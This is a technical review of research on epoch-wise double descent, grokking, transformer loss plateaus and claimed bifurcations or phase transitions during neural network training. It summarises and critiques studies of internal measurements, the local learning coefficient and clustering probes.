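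Noise does not produce the hump in this valley either. Borkar argues that the accumulated noise grows as the square root of the number of steps and the jitter in proportion to it. In the quadratic valley, however, the steep walls keep pulling x back. If the noise in each gradient has variance s², the average loss across the valley approaches

as² / (4(1 − ac₁)).

If the loss across the valley starts above this level, it falls towards that level at every step. The same is true of the loss along the valley, so a run that starts with a high loss in both directions has no hump on average.

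The loss could have a hump if the valley changed during training. The formula gives 0.5as² for ac₁ = 0.5 and 2.5as² for ac₁ = 0.9, so the loss could rise if the slow weights moved into a narrower part of the valley, then fall again if the valley widened. Borkar's argument does not include such a change. Its fast and slow stages fit a hump in the test error better, because fast weights can overfit before slow weights have moved far, even without jitter or noisy gradients.

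### What a second descent implies about bifurcations

Double descent can occur without a bifurcation, so it is not by itself evidence of one. In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) note that researchers have interpreted such curves as signs of phase transitions or other qualitative shifts in learning. In the linear models above, however, only the sizes of the weights change during training.

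Stephenson and Lee's "phase diagram" and critical noise levels describe differences between separate training runs with different amounts of noise. The whole test-error curve has a different shape on either side of a critical level. These terms are easy to misread as describing a moment within a single run when the model changes.

The models do not rule out a bifurcation in a nonlinear network whose test-error curve looks the same as the linear regression's. For example, a recurrent network might overfit some features early and later learn a rhythm by passing through a Hopf bifurcation, which would lower its test error a second time.

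## Measurements inside networks during double descent

The internal organisation of a nonlinear network may change while its test error falls, rises and falls again. Researchers have looked for this mostly in feedforward image classifiers. Although activity in these networks cannot begin to oscillate, measurements can still show whether a second descent comes with an internal change and whether that change is gradual or sudden.

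Most of these studies use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. The researchers give some training images wrong labels to make the hump in the test error larger. The test images keep their correct labels.

### Sensitivity to the input

In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) trained convolutional networks of different widths for 4,000 epochs each on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. During training, they measured how steeply the loss on each training image changed with the image's pixels. In networks wide enough to fit all the training labels, this sensitivity followed the test error through its double descent. In narrower networks, neither the sensitivity nor the test error fell again after rising.

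The measure is the norm of the Jacobian of the loss with respect to the 3,072 pixel values of an image. Because the loss is a single number, this Jacobian is a list of derivatives and, unlike the Jacobian of the activity dynamics, has no eigenvalues. Its norm therefore gives no information about oscillation.

The sensitivity can also fall simply because the network becomes more confident. For cross-entropy, the usual loss in classification, the derivatives are

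∇ₓL = Gᵀ(p − y).

G holds the derivatives of the network's ten output scores with respect to the pixels, p is the list of predicted probabilities, and y is 1 for the assigned label and 0 for the others. If the probability of the assigned label rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and the other nine keep their proportions, p − y shrinks tenfold, so the measured sensitivity also falls tenfold even if G stays the same. Gamba and colleagues also averaged the sensitivity over slightly altered copies of the images to look beyond the training points, but not for their measurements over training time.

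They also showed that low sensitivity does not guarantee low test error. When they gave every training image a wrong label, the sensitivity around the training images still peaked and then fell as the networks became larger, although the networks classified test images no better than chance. In another experiment, they concentrated the wrong labels in 20 of the 100 classes in the CIFAR-100 dataset. Double descent over network size appeared for test images from the other 80 classes but not for images from the 20 corrupted classes.

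A follow-up, *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent* (2023), reports that the average curvature of the loss with respect to the weights also peaked at the network size just large enough to fit the data. This result again comes from comparing separate trained networks.

### How networks fit wrong labels

In *Deep Exploration of Epoch-Wise Double Descent in Noisy Data*, Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) measured separately how networks learn correct and wrong labels. They trained three fully connected networks, with two, four and six hidden layers, on CIFAR-10 with 30% wrong labels. Only the deepest had a second descent. For about 100 epochs it learned only the correctly labelled images. It then began to fit the wrong labels too, and its test loss rose until about epoch 7,000 before falling again.

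By the end of training, the six-layer network fitted the wrong labels closely and still did well on test images, a combination known as benign overfitting. The four-layer and two-layer networks fitted the training labels about as closely after up to a million epochs, but the four-layer network's test loss stagnated and the two-layer network's rose without descending again. Fitting the wrong labels is therefore not enough to produce a second descent.

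A network that fits every label must classify one picture of a frog as a frog and a similar but mislabelled picture as a truck. To find where the network separates the two, Kubo and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over the correctly labelled frogs and, separately, over the mislabelled ones. They computed the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, and did the same for the other nine classes.

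The similarity fell during training, especially in layers near the output. In the six-layer network it started to fall around epoch 1,000, well before the second descent, when the network began to learn the wrong labels quickly. The four-layer network separated the two groups about as much, starting at about the same epoch, but had no second descent. The two-layer network separated them only weakly. Separation may therefore be necessary for a second descent in such networks, but it is not sufficient.

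In the two deeper networks, correctly classified test images had activations like those of correctly labelled training images, while misclassified test images had activations like those of mislabelled training images. Kubo and colleagues take this as evidence of two distinct pathways. However, they sorted the test images by the network's output, which depends on these same activations, so the sorting partly guarantees the result.

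According to *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent* (2023), wider networks isolate each mislabelled image among correctly labelled images of the same true class. *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations* (2025) reports that very large networks have nearly the same hidden representations with or without moderate label noise, but that the scores just before the final probabilities depend strongly on the noise.

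Chou and colleagues divided a ResNet18 into its last layer, called the readout, and all the earlier layers, which compute the features. They trained it on CIFAR-10 for 4,000 epochs with 0%, 10% or 20% wrong labels and saved the network at 200 points during training. At each point, they fitted a new linear classifier, called a probe, to the features and compared it with the network's own readout.

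While the network's test accuracy declined, the probe's accuracy only levelled off. This suggests that much of the decline came from the readout, which fits Stephenson and Lee's finding that recalculating the last layer removes the hump. But the features did deteriorate by another measure, the critical dimension, which rose while test accuracy fell. The critical dimension is roughly the fewest dimensions onto which one can randomly project the features and still have an even chance of separating the classes with flat boundaries.

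The two groups interpret the second descent differently. Kubo and colleagues propose that a small part of the network handles the general patterns, which leaves the rest free to memorise wrong labels. Chou and colleagues found that during the recovery the features matched the wrong training labels better than the correct ones. They conclude that wrong labels dominate the updates to the readout, and they call the recovery spurious. Their conclusion does not explain why accuracy on correctly labelled test images improves. Kubo and colleagues' proposal would explain the improvement, but they have not tested the proposal by altering the features.

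### Internal changes without a second descent

As the second descent began in Kubo and colleagues' six-layer network, one neuron in the second hidden layer became far more active than the others. Its activation eventually exceeded ten times the root mean square of the rest of the layer. The size of the activation depended on what the image showed, not on its assigned label. Kubo and colleagues suggest that the neuron helps compress the input so that the network needs fewer units for the general patterns.

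Similar neurons appeared in the other two networks shortly before epoch 1,000,000, without a second descent. Kubo and colleagues cite work on language models in which deleting a single weight behind such an activation severely damaged the output. They did not try a deletion in their own network, so the only evidence that the neuron contributes to the second descent is that the two coincided in time in one network.

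In *On the Relationship Between Double Descent of CNNs and Shape/Texture Bias*, Iwase, Takahashi and colleagues (2025) studied which image properties a network responds to. They trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels, starting from weights pretrained to classify a larger image collection. During training, they showed the network pairs of images with the same shape or the same texture, and used the units' responses to estimate what share of the last convolutional layer encodes each property.

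The shape share and the test error fell together until epoch 12, with a correlation of 0.90, then rose together until epoch 41, with a correlation of 0.77. The texture share moved in the opposite direction. From epoch 41 to epoch 1,000, which includes the second descent, the correlation between shape share and test error was −0.03. There could still be a relationship early in this phase that a correlation over so many epochs doesn't show, and Iwase and colleagues did see the shape share fall again during the phase.

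The relationship also depended heavily on the set-up. The correlation over the first two phases was 0.78 with 20% wrong labels but −0.56 with 60%. In two other architectures, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, it was −0.51 and practically zero, respectively. For CIFAR-100, the paper gives both −0.69 and 0.13. With no wrong labels, the shape and texture shares still rose and fell repeatedly, although the test error had no double descent.

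Iwase and colleagues doubt that shape and texture directly cause double descent. If they did, the two shares should peak one after the other, but the shares moved in opposite directions. This opposition is weak evidence either way because it comes partly from the method, which turns the two scores into competing shares of one total. The swings at 0% label noise are a stronger reason for doubt.

### What produces or removes the hump

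Changing the data or the training procedure gives better evidence of causes than comparing two curves. When Chou and colleagues trained on correct labels only, the hump disappeared, and so did the accompanying changes in the features and the readout. The wrong labels were therefore necessary for the hump in this set-up, but they might have caused the hump and the internal changes separately.

Some of the other interventions that remove the hump also suggest that the later layers are involved. Stephenson and Lee recalculated the last layer, and Heckel and Yilmaz slowed the training of later layers. The separation of correct and wrong labels was also strongest near the output, and of the four layers Iwase and colleagues examined, only the last showed a clear swing in shape and texture. The neuron with the very large activation, however, was in an early layer. None of these studies changed an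 internal quantity on its own, for example by preventing the separation while leaving the labels and the rest of training unchanged.

Epoch-wise double descent can occur without deliberately wrong labels. In *Double Descent and Overparameterization in Particle Physics Data*, Vigl and Heinrich (2025) trained fully connected networks to sort simulated particle collisions into four classes, one with hypothetical supersymmetric particles and three with known background processes. They do not report adding wrong labels. Large networks had epoch-wise double descent on 7 million collisions in which some classes were much more common than others, but not on 800,000 collisions divided equally among the classes.

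Vigl and Heinrich suspect that the imbalance slows the learning of some features, which would fit the explanation based on fast and slow features. But the two training sets differed in size as well as in class balance. Because the batch size was the same, each epoch on the larger set contained nearly nine times as many weight updates. One could separate these effects by training on an unbalanced sample of 800,000 collisions from the larger set. The study measured only the loss, so it does not show what changed inside the networks.

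They found another case in a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It learned to estimate the momentum of particle jets (narrow sprays of particles) from 40,000 examples. Its test loss also fell, rose and fell again, but the second minimum was no better than the first.

The rise in test loss and the second descent may have different causes. In the image-generating networks studied in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, test loss reached its first minimum after about 10,000 updates and then rose, in much the same way at every width. The second descent appeared only in the wider networks and was steepest in the widest.

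### Whether the changes are sudden

None of the studies of feedforward networks tested whether an internal quantity changed discontinuously. Their measurements were also too far apart, or too heavily smoothed, to distinguish a jump from a fast but continuous change.

| Study | Internal measure | Also seen without a second descent? | Spacing of the measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamba and colleagues | sensitivity of the loss to pixels | yes, across network sizes with all labels wrong | 72 saved networks in 4,000 epochs |
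| Kubo and colleagues | separation of correctly and wrongly labelled images | yes, in the four-layer network | 1,000 epochs around the start of the second descent |
| Kubo and colleagues | one very large activation | yes, much later in both smaller networks | not stated separately |
| Chou and colleagues | probe accuracy, critical dimension, match with labels | not in the control with correct labels | about 40 epochs near epoch 1,000 |
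| Iwase and colleagues | shape and texture shares | yes, with correct labels | one epoch, with curves averaged over five |

Kubo and colleagues spaced their measurements of separation logarithmically, for example at epochs 6,000, 7,000 and 8,000. Consecutive measurements at that stage are about 98,000 weight updates apart, so a sharp corner in the curve could be a slow change.

A simple way to test whether the change is smooth or abrupt would be to save the weights more often around it. If a quantity changes smoothly, halving the interval between saves roughly halves the largest difference between neighbouring measurements. If it jumps, that difference stays about the same however short the interval. Repeating this with several random seeds would show whether the change happens at the same point relative to the test-error curve.

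### Repeated drops in a recurrent network

Wei, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Descents in Deep Learning as a Sequence of Order-Chaos Transitions*, come closest to observing double descent and activity dynamics together. They trained an LSTM with 60 hidden units to distinguish positive film reviews from negative ones, without adding wrong labels, and deliberately continued training for 1,000 epochs. In the second half of training, the test loss repeatedly rose slowly and then dropped within a single epoch, completing about eight such cycles.

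After every epoch, the researchers gave the network 500 test reviews and then let it run for about 1,100 time steps with zero input. They slightly disturbed the hidden state at the start of this zero-input run and measured the distance between the disturbed and undisturbed runs at the end. They call the network ordered if the two runs merge and chaotic if they remain apart.

They also estimated the Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which a tiny difference grows per time step. At an exponent of 0.01, a difference grows about 22,000-fold over 1,000 steps, and at −0.01 it shrinks by the same factor.

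The test loss was lowest at epoch 114, when the activity first became chaotic. In the later cycles, the activity became more chaotic as the test loss rose, and several of the sudden drops coincided with a return to order. However, a smaller drop near epoch 650 did not show up in the long-run measurements. Wei and colleagues attribute this drop to a change in how the activity behaves before it settles.

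Wei and colleagues reproduced the repeated drops in ten of 20 networks trained on a second collection of reviews. These ten had 100 hidden units and a higher learning rate, and each had 12 to 18 sharp drops in test loss. The other ten had 60 units and a lower learning rate. Their activity was mostly ordered, and none had such drops. This supports a link between chaos and the drops, but the two groups also differed in size and learning rate.

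In some runs the activity did not become fully ordered at a drop. Wei and colleagues suggest that the ordered phase may have been too short to detect with one measurement per epoch. *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) explains that a drop may also accompany a switch from one chaotic attractor to another, without a return to order.

Unlike ordinary epoch-wise double descent, these cycles appear mainly in the test loss, and the network's accuracy changed little. The loss rose mainly because the network became more confident in its wrong answers. It dropped suddenly when the network became less confident, without classifying many more reviews correctly. Wei and colleagues leave open whether these cycles are related to epoch-wise double descent.

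The training algorithm may also contribute. The repeated drops disappeared when plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam, which Wei and colleagues attribute to the weights moving more slowly. But Adam can become unstable and change the weights abruptly, which could alter the loss and the activity at the same moment. One could test whether chaos causes the cycles by keeping the LSTM's weights in a range that allows only one attractor, as Ribeiro and colleagues did, and checking whether the cycles still occur.

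These measurements also do not identify the bifurcations. Between epochs 50 and 100, the network's final states fell into two groups. Two stable fixed points would produce this pattern, but so would a single cycle that alternates between two states, because the plot shows only the last time step of each review. After a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation, the final states could lie along a closed curve and look chaotic in the same plot. The Lyapunov exponent would then be close to zero, since differences in phase neither grow nor shrink. Locating the fixed points and computing their eigenvalues would distinguish these cases, but Wei and colleagues did neither.

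### The missing experiment

As of late 2026, no published study appears to track the fixed points and cycles of a recurrent network through an epoch-wise double descent of its test error. The test loss of Ger and Barak's imitation-trained controller had the shape of a double descent, but the controller was tested on a different task from the one it was trained on.

The day-and-night task in *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with Recurrent Neural Networks* would be a natural starting point, because the network has to learn an internal rhythm. The original networks learned within one or two passes through the data, so they had little opportunity to overfit. Training for thousands of epochs on a small, fixed set of sequences with some wrong answers might make the test error rise before the network learns the rhythm. This is not guaranteed, so the first step would be to find a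 training set and noise level that produce the rise.

The researchers would then save the weights at short intervals and follow the fixed points under each input symbol. With piecewise-linear units, they could also use SCYFI to look for cycles. If, across many random seeds, the test error began its second descent whenever a fixed point lost stability and a closed orbit appeared, that would be good evidence that the two are linked. Runs with only correct answers would show whether the same bifurcation also occurs without a hump in the test error.

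Researchers could test for causation by keeping the leading eigenvalues inside the unit circle and checking whether the second descent still happens. A limit just below 1 would be too weak, because a slowly fading oscillation could still serve as a clock for 60 steps. At a modulus of 0.9, only about 0.2% of the oscillation's amplitude would remain after those steps. The limit might also impair learning in general, in which case accuracy would also fall on symbol b, which does not require a clock.

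## Loss plateaus and sudden drops in transformers

Most current language models are transformers, not recurrent networks. A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as words or parts of words, and keeps a hidden state for each token. Each layer updates these states in two steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens (in language models, only earlier ones), and then a small feedforward network transforms each state separately.

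In a single forward pass, a transformer applies each layer's weights once and stops after a fixed number of layers. No single rule repeatedly updates the hidden state, so the question of whether the activity settles or oscillates does not apply in its usual form. When generating text, a transformer receives its own outputs as inputs, but each new token lengthens the sequence, so the fixed-point condition F(h) = h does not carry over directly.

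Transformer loss curves have long plateaus and sudden drops. To find out what changes inside the network, researchers measure which positions receive attention, how similar the hidden states are across positions, and how flat the loss surface is around the current weights.

### Attention improves before the loss drops

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head (a unit that determines which positions the model draws on) to add neighbouring numbers. The input is a list of 16 random numbers from 1 to 16. The first output copies the first number, and every later output is the sum of a number and the one before it, modulo 17 (the remainder after division by 17). For example, a list that begins 5, 14, 2 should give 5, 2, 16.

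Every training step used 256 new lists, so the network had no fixed training set to memorise, and training and test loss were nearly identical. The loss still plateaued and then dropped sharply.

During the plateau, the network copied the first number correctly but got most of the others wrong. It also repeated itself, and within about 50 steps roughly 80% of its outputs matched the one that followed, compared with about 6% in the correct answers. The hidden states at every output position except the first became nearly parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. Neither pattern was present before training.

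To solve the task, each output position has to attend only to the one or two input numbers it needs. Gopalani and Hu measured the share of attention that went to these numbers and found that it rose gradually from near 0 to near 0.8. Between steps 50 and 150, the loss barely fell, but the share rose noticeably, and the repetition and the similarity of the hidden states declined.

They then changed the attention directly to see whether it was holding up the loss.

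| Change to training | Peak similarity of hidden states | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| none | about 0.95 | long plateau |
| attention to the needed numbers multiplied by 10 from the start | about 0.6, very briefly | faster |
| the same attention multiplied by 0.2 or 0.5 | high for much longer | much slower |
| embeddings and the weights that direct attention fixed at their final values | about 0.45 | no significant plateau |
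| embeddings and all attention weights fixed at their final values | about 0.15 | no significant plateau, slightly faster still |
| only the feedforward weights or the embeddings fixed at their final values | still high | plateau remained |

The embeddings are the lists of numbers that represent the tokens when they enter the network. Multiplying the attention by 10 can also enlarge the gradient that reaches the attention weights. The experiments with fixed weights avoid this side effect and are good evidence that learning where to attend was the bottleneck.

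The attention improved continuously, so these results do not show a bifurcation. Gopalani and Hu leave open why it improved so slowly. A saddle in weight space is one possible cause, as in linear networks, but they point out that existing saddle-based theory for transformers relies on assumptions such as extremely small initial weights.

The repetition probably occurs because repeating is easy to learn. When the task was to output the first number 16 times, the loss had no noticeable plateau. In another task, the network had to output running totals, and no two neighbouring correct answers were equal. The network rarely repeated a token immediately in this task, but early in training it used only a few different tokens, and the similarity of its hidden states reached 0.8.

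Large language models go through a similar stage. Gopalani and Hu examined versions of four openly available Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, saved during training. The average similarity rose from 0.4–0.65 before training to above 0.9 within a few steps, and many of the models' answers were a single repeated token. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, the similarity fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. Gopalani and Hu did not alter the attention in these models, so the evidence that attention is the bottleneck comes only from small transformers.

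### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training examples perfectly long before its test accuracy rises from near chance. In 2022, Alethea Power and co-authors described the effect in small transformers that learned arithmetic from an incomplete table of results. Unlike the networks of Gopalani and Hu, these transformers saw the same examples repeatedly and could memorise them.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and co-authors worked out how one such transformer performed addition modulo a prime number. It represented each number as angles on several circles and combined the angles using trigonometric identities. The circuit, meaning the weights that carry out this calculation, formed gradually while test accuracy was still poor. Test accuracy rose when weight decay removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the circuit's output. Accuracy can therefore rise suddenly even when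 the underlying computation changes gradually.

Chou and colleagues also found early progress when they trained transformers and feedforward networks on modular addition, on combining permutations and on sparse parity, where the answer depends on only three of 40 inputs. They tracked the critical dimension, which falls as the classes become easier to separate. On the training data, 20–80% of its total fall came before test accuracy began to rise. On the test data, the figure was 5–50%, so in some cases there was little early progress that would help with new examples.

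Over the same period, the features caused last-layer updates to improve the fit to the training examples much more than to the test examples. This difference shrank as test accuracy rose and was much smaller in comparable networks that did not grok.

### Whether grokking and double descent share a cause

Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, proposed that both effects occur when a network first learns patterns that generalise poorly and later learns a pattern that takes longer to learn but generalises well. This extends the explanation that double descent occurs because networks learn features at different speeds.

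In their model, pattern i correctly classifies a fraction pᵢ(t) of the training examples at time t, and this fraction rises along an S-shaped curve. If the patterns act independently, the training accuracy is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Each pattern also has a fixed probability of being right on test examples. When several patterns apply to an example, the model averages their probabilities, unless one of them is a pattern that training ultimately favours, in which case it uses only that pattern's probability.

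Suppose a simple rule that always generalises quickly covers 70% of examples. Memorisation, which never generalises, then covers all of them. Finally, a slow rule that training favours covers 90% and always generalises. Test accuracy rises to 70%, falls to 35% because memorisation and the simple rule carry equal weight where both apply, and then reaches about 94%. This is double descent, seen in accuracy instead of error. If the simple rule covers only 2% of examples and the slow rule eventually covers all of them, test accuracy goes from 2% to 1% to 100%, which looks like grokking.

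The model's ability to produce both curves is only weak evidence for it, because the coverage, speed and accuracy of each pattern can be adjusted separately. Davies and colleagues therefore looked for grokking over model size, which nobody had shown before. They trained transformers of different widths on division modulo 97 for up to 400,000 steps. As width increased, the test loss fell, rose and fell again, and test accuracy was high only in networks much wider than needed to fit the training data. This supports a parallel between model size and training time, but Nakkiran and colleagues' effective model complexity also implies that parallel.

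Early in training, the network quickly learned that zero divided by any other number is zero, which raised its test accuracy slightly above chance. As it memorised the other training examples, its accuracy on the remaining test examples fell below chance. The grokking run thus contained a small double descent.

Weight decay is harder to reconcile with a shared cause for double descent and grokking. In Pezeshki and colleagues' model of double descent, it can prevent the second descent, but in grokking it speeds up the late improvement. Davies and colleagues suggest that it hinders memorisation and so helps the slow pattern, but their model omits weight decay, so it cannot be used to test this.

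*Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) measures the complexity of a network's predictions separately for training and test inputs. When test error kept falling after the network had fit the training data perfectly, the two measures diverged, as they also do in double descent over model size.

Chou and colleagues found that features improved gradually in the arithmetic and parity tasks, whereas in double descent with wrong labels they deteriorated as test accuracy fell. Features also deteriorated in an example of grokking on handwritten digits, first reported in *Omnigrok* (2022), before test accuracy rose. That experiment used initial weights more than four times their usual size and only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Under standard training, both the delay in generalisation and the deterioration disappeared. Delayed generalisation can therefore accompany either improving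 or deteriorating features, which makes a single explanation for all cases less likely.

Researchers also disagree about whether grokking is a phase transition. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) cites arguments for an abrupt, first-order transition as well as work that compares grokking to the slow relaxation of glass.

### The local learning coefficient

Researchers can use singular learning theory to look for internal changes in a network without knowing in advance what the network will learn. The theory describes statistical models with degenerate loss surfaces, where some changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged or nearly so. Its central measure is the local learning coefficient, λ.

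Take a minimum of the loss and consider all nearby weights whose loss is at most ε higher. As ε shrinks, the volume of this set shrinks roughly as

V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

apart from a possible logarithmic factor. For one weight with loss w², the set runs from −√ε to +√ε, so λ is ½. For w⁴ it is ¼. Reducing ε by a factor of 100 shrinks the set 10-fold in the first case and only about 3-fold in the second. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. At an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, λ is half the number of weights, and a lower value means a more degenerate minimum.

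The Hessian is a cruder measure than λ because it cannot distinguish w⁴ from a completely flat direction. Both have a second derivative of 0 at w = 0, but their λ values differ.

### Transitions as the data grow and during training

The local learning coefficient matters in Bayesian statistics, which assigns a probability to every possible setting of the weights, given n training examples. The region around a minimum with loss L has a free energy, the negative logarithm of its probability up to a constant, of approximately

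F = nL + λ ln n.

The region with the lowest F is the most probable. With few examples, a low λ can outweigh a higher loss. As n grows, the loss matters more and the most probable region can change abruptly.

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) studies this in a small network that compresses several features into fewer dimensions and reconstructs them. With six features and two dimensions, each feature corresponds to an arrow in a plane. At many of the points where the gradient is zero, the arrows form a regular polygon. The pentagon, which leaves out one feature, has a loss of 0.06874 and λ = 7, while the hexagon has a loss of 0.04819 and λ = 8.5.

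The formula predicts that the pentagon is more probable at n = 200, with F ≈ 50.8 against 54.7 for the hexagon. At n = 1,000 the hexagon is more probable, with F ≈ 106.9 against 117.1 for the pentagon. The two are equally probable near n = 445. Including the terms that the formula omits moves the predicted transition to about n = 600, and sampling from the probability distribution confirmed a change near that value.

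Chen and colleagues also trained such networks by stochastic gradient descent. The loss plateaued while the weights were near one of the polygons and dropped when they moved to another. The estimated λ rose with each drop.

In the Bayesian transition, the number of examples changes and no weights move over time. The pentagon and the hexagon both exist throughout, and only their probabilities change. In a training run, the loss function stays the same while the weights move from near one polygon to near another. Neither transition is strictly a bifurcation, because no minimum or saddle of the expected loss has to appear, vanish or change stability.

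Chen and colleagues propose that each transition in training has an underlying Bayesian transition. The falling loss and rising λ fit this hypothesis. However, both kinds of transition depend on the same loss surface, so they could involve the same polygons even if neither explained the other. The formula for F also doesn't include training time, so it cannot predict how long a plateau will last.

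*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) makes this separation explicit for networks with quadratic units. In this account, λ determines which of several solutions with almost no loss is statistically preferable, but the training algorithm governs the move between them. Grokking is then a move from a memorising solution with a higher λ to a generalising one with a lower λ, whereas the changes in the polygon network increase λ.

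### Stages that the loss does not show

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024), Hoogland, Wang and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of two small transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and was given pairs of inputs and outputs from an unknown linear rule, from which it had to predict the output for a new input.

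To estimate λ, they used a noisy form of gradient descent to sample weights near each checkpoint, with an added term that kept the samples close. The more degenerate the surface, the less the average loss of these samples rises above the loss at the checkpoint. They divided training into stages at the points where the curve of λ levelled off, then looked for changes in the network during each stage.

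| Transformer | Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 0–900 | predicts the next token from the current one |
| Language model | 900–6,500 | learns common sequences of three or four tokens |
| Language model | 6,500–8,500 | some heads increasingly attend to the previous token |
| Language model | 8,500–17,000 | induction heads form |
| Linear rules | 0–1,000 | predicts zero, the best answer that ignores the examples |
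| Linear rules | 1,000–40,000 | learns to infer the rule from the examples |
| Linear rules | 40,000–126,000 | many weights that rescale the final hidden state go to zero |
| Linear rules | 126,000–320,000 | similar collapses spread to earlier layers |

If B followed A earlier in the text, an induction head helps the network predict B after the next A. Each transformer also had a fifth stage, in which Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change.

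Late in training, the linear-rule transformer kept improving its predictions on typical sequences but became worse at inferring rules from unusually large inputs. The test loss did not reveal this decline because it included too few such inputs. Over the same period, λ fell markedly, probably because the collapsed weights made many other weights irrelevant to the output.

The language model also changed internally before its behaviour did. In the second stage, the heads that later formed the induction circuit began to pass information to one another, before their attention patterns or the model's outputs showed any sign of the circuit. Haputhanthri and colleagues saw a similar hidden reorganisation in a recurrent network.

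Most of the stages therefore coincide with recognisable changes, and other training runs had similar stages. The results still call for caution because, in theory, λ is defined only at a minimum of the loss, but Hoogland and colleagues estimated it throughout training. They could not explain why λ fell during the language model's third stage, and they did not test whether changes in degeneracy cause changes in the network. They also note that bifurcation theory focuses on degeneracy at the boundaries between stages, while their method measures how degeneracy changes over a stage.

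### A pitchfork bifurcation in a probe

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, derives an actual bifurcation by attaching a probe that does not affect the network's training. The probe models the network's activations as a mixture of K round clusters. It learns the clusters' centres and a shared precision β, the inverse of each cluster's variance.

The simplest case has two centres at +m and −m and activations z that vary along a line, symmetrically around zero, with variance v. At the best fit,

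m = average of z tanh(βmz).

For small m, the right-hand side is approximately βvm, so the centres stay together at zero when βv is below 1 and move apart when it exceeds 1. This is the same kind of pitchfork bifurcation as in the single recurrent unit x′ = −x + w tanh(x), with βv in place of w.

In the general case, Yang calculates the Hessian of the probe's loss when all K centres coincide. Its lowest eigenvalue is

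(β/K)(1 − βv),

where v is now the variance in the direction in which the activations vary most. The eigenvalue becomes negative when β exceeds β_c = 1/v. In words, the centres separate once the probe assumes clusters narrower than the overall spread of the activations.

This condition can hold even when the activations don't form clusters. In a control experiment with a single round cloud of points, the centres still separated, but in a random direction and about 1/27 as far as with two real clusters at the same β/β_c.

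Yang applied the probe to small transformers that learned modular addition. In runs with the strongest weight decay, β passed β_c at about step 37, but test accuracy did not rise until about step 8,900. Yang interprets the interval as a plateau on which the representation is already unstable but has not yet escaped. However, the crossing does not predict grokking by itself. Without weight decay, it came at about step 36, but none of the three networks grokked within 50,000 steps, and these networks had the highest final β/β_c.

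Weaker weight decay lengthened the delay. At a tenth of the strongest weight decay, test accuracy rose at about step 147,000, roughly 17 times as late as at the strongest. Yang fits the delay as proportional to the weight decay raised to the power −1.23, but does not derive this exponent from the bifurcation. *Omnigrok* derives a delay inversely proportional to the weight decay from how training and test loss depend on the size of the weights. This predicts a delay 10 times as long, which is less accurate here, but the derivation requires no bifurcation.

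The argument connecting the probe to grokking also has a gap. The pitchfork equation describes the separation of the probe's centres, but Yang detects the end of the plateau with a different quantity, which compares the scatter of the network's activations within each class with the distance between classes. Yang assumes that the same equation governs both quantities, and adds a term for weight decay, but does not derive this from the network's own training.

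Whether a crossing is visible depends partly on the probe's initial β. Yang starts β at e^(−2.5), or about 0.08, so a crossing during training requires v to be below about 12 at the start. In one layer of a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, this initial β was already about 13 times β_c, and no crossing appeared. Starting at e^(−6) would put β below β_c, so a crossing would appear as β grew, with no change to the language model.

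Multiplying the activations at some point in the network by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged, but v rises 100-fold and β_c falls 100-fold. The bifurcation that Yang proves is therefore a property of the probe. It shows that the probe's centres have lost stability, not that the network computes differently or that its weights have passed through a bifurcation. The ratio β/β_c may still help to monitor training, because it responds to changes in the spread of the activations.

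The "feature lottery" of the title concerns sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct another network's activations using many units, only a few of which are active at once. Yang trained one with 2,048 units on activations from the Pythia model. For each unit, Yang measured how often the 100 tokens that activated it most were the same part of speech. Units that scored in the top tenth after 5% of training averaged 0.82 by the end of training, compared with 0.47 for those in the bottom tenth and about 0.22 for random tokens.

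This early specialisation is a real and possibly useful finding, but it cannot show whether the language model underwent a transition, because the Pythia model's weights did not change during the experiment. The correlation between early and final scores also grew gradually, from 0.16 at step 261, where Yang places the bifurcation, to 0.41 at step 1,000 and 0.88 at step 10,000. Establishing a bifurcation in the autoencoder's training would require finding a fixed point of its own weight dynamics that loses stability when the units begin to specialise. Yang derives such a loss of stability only for the probe.
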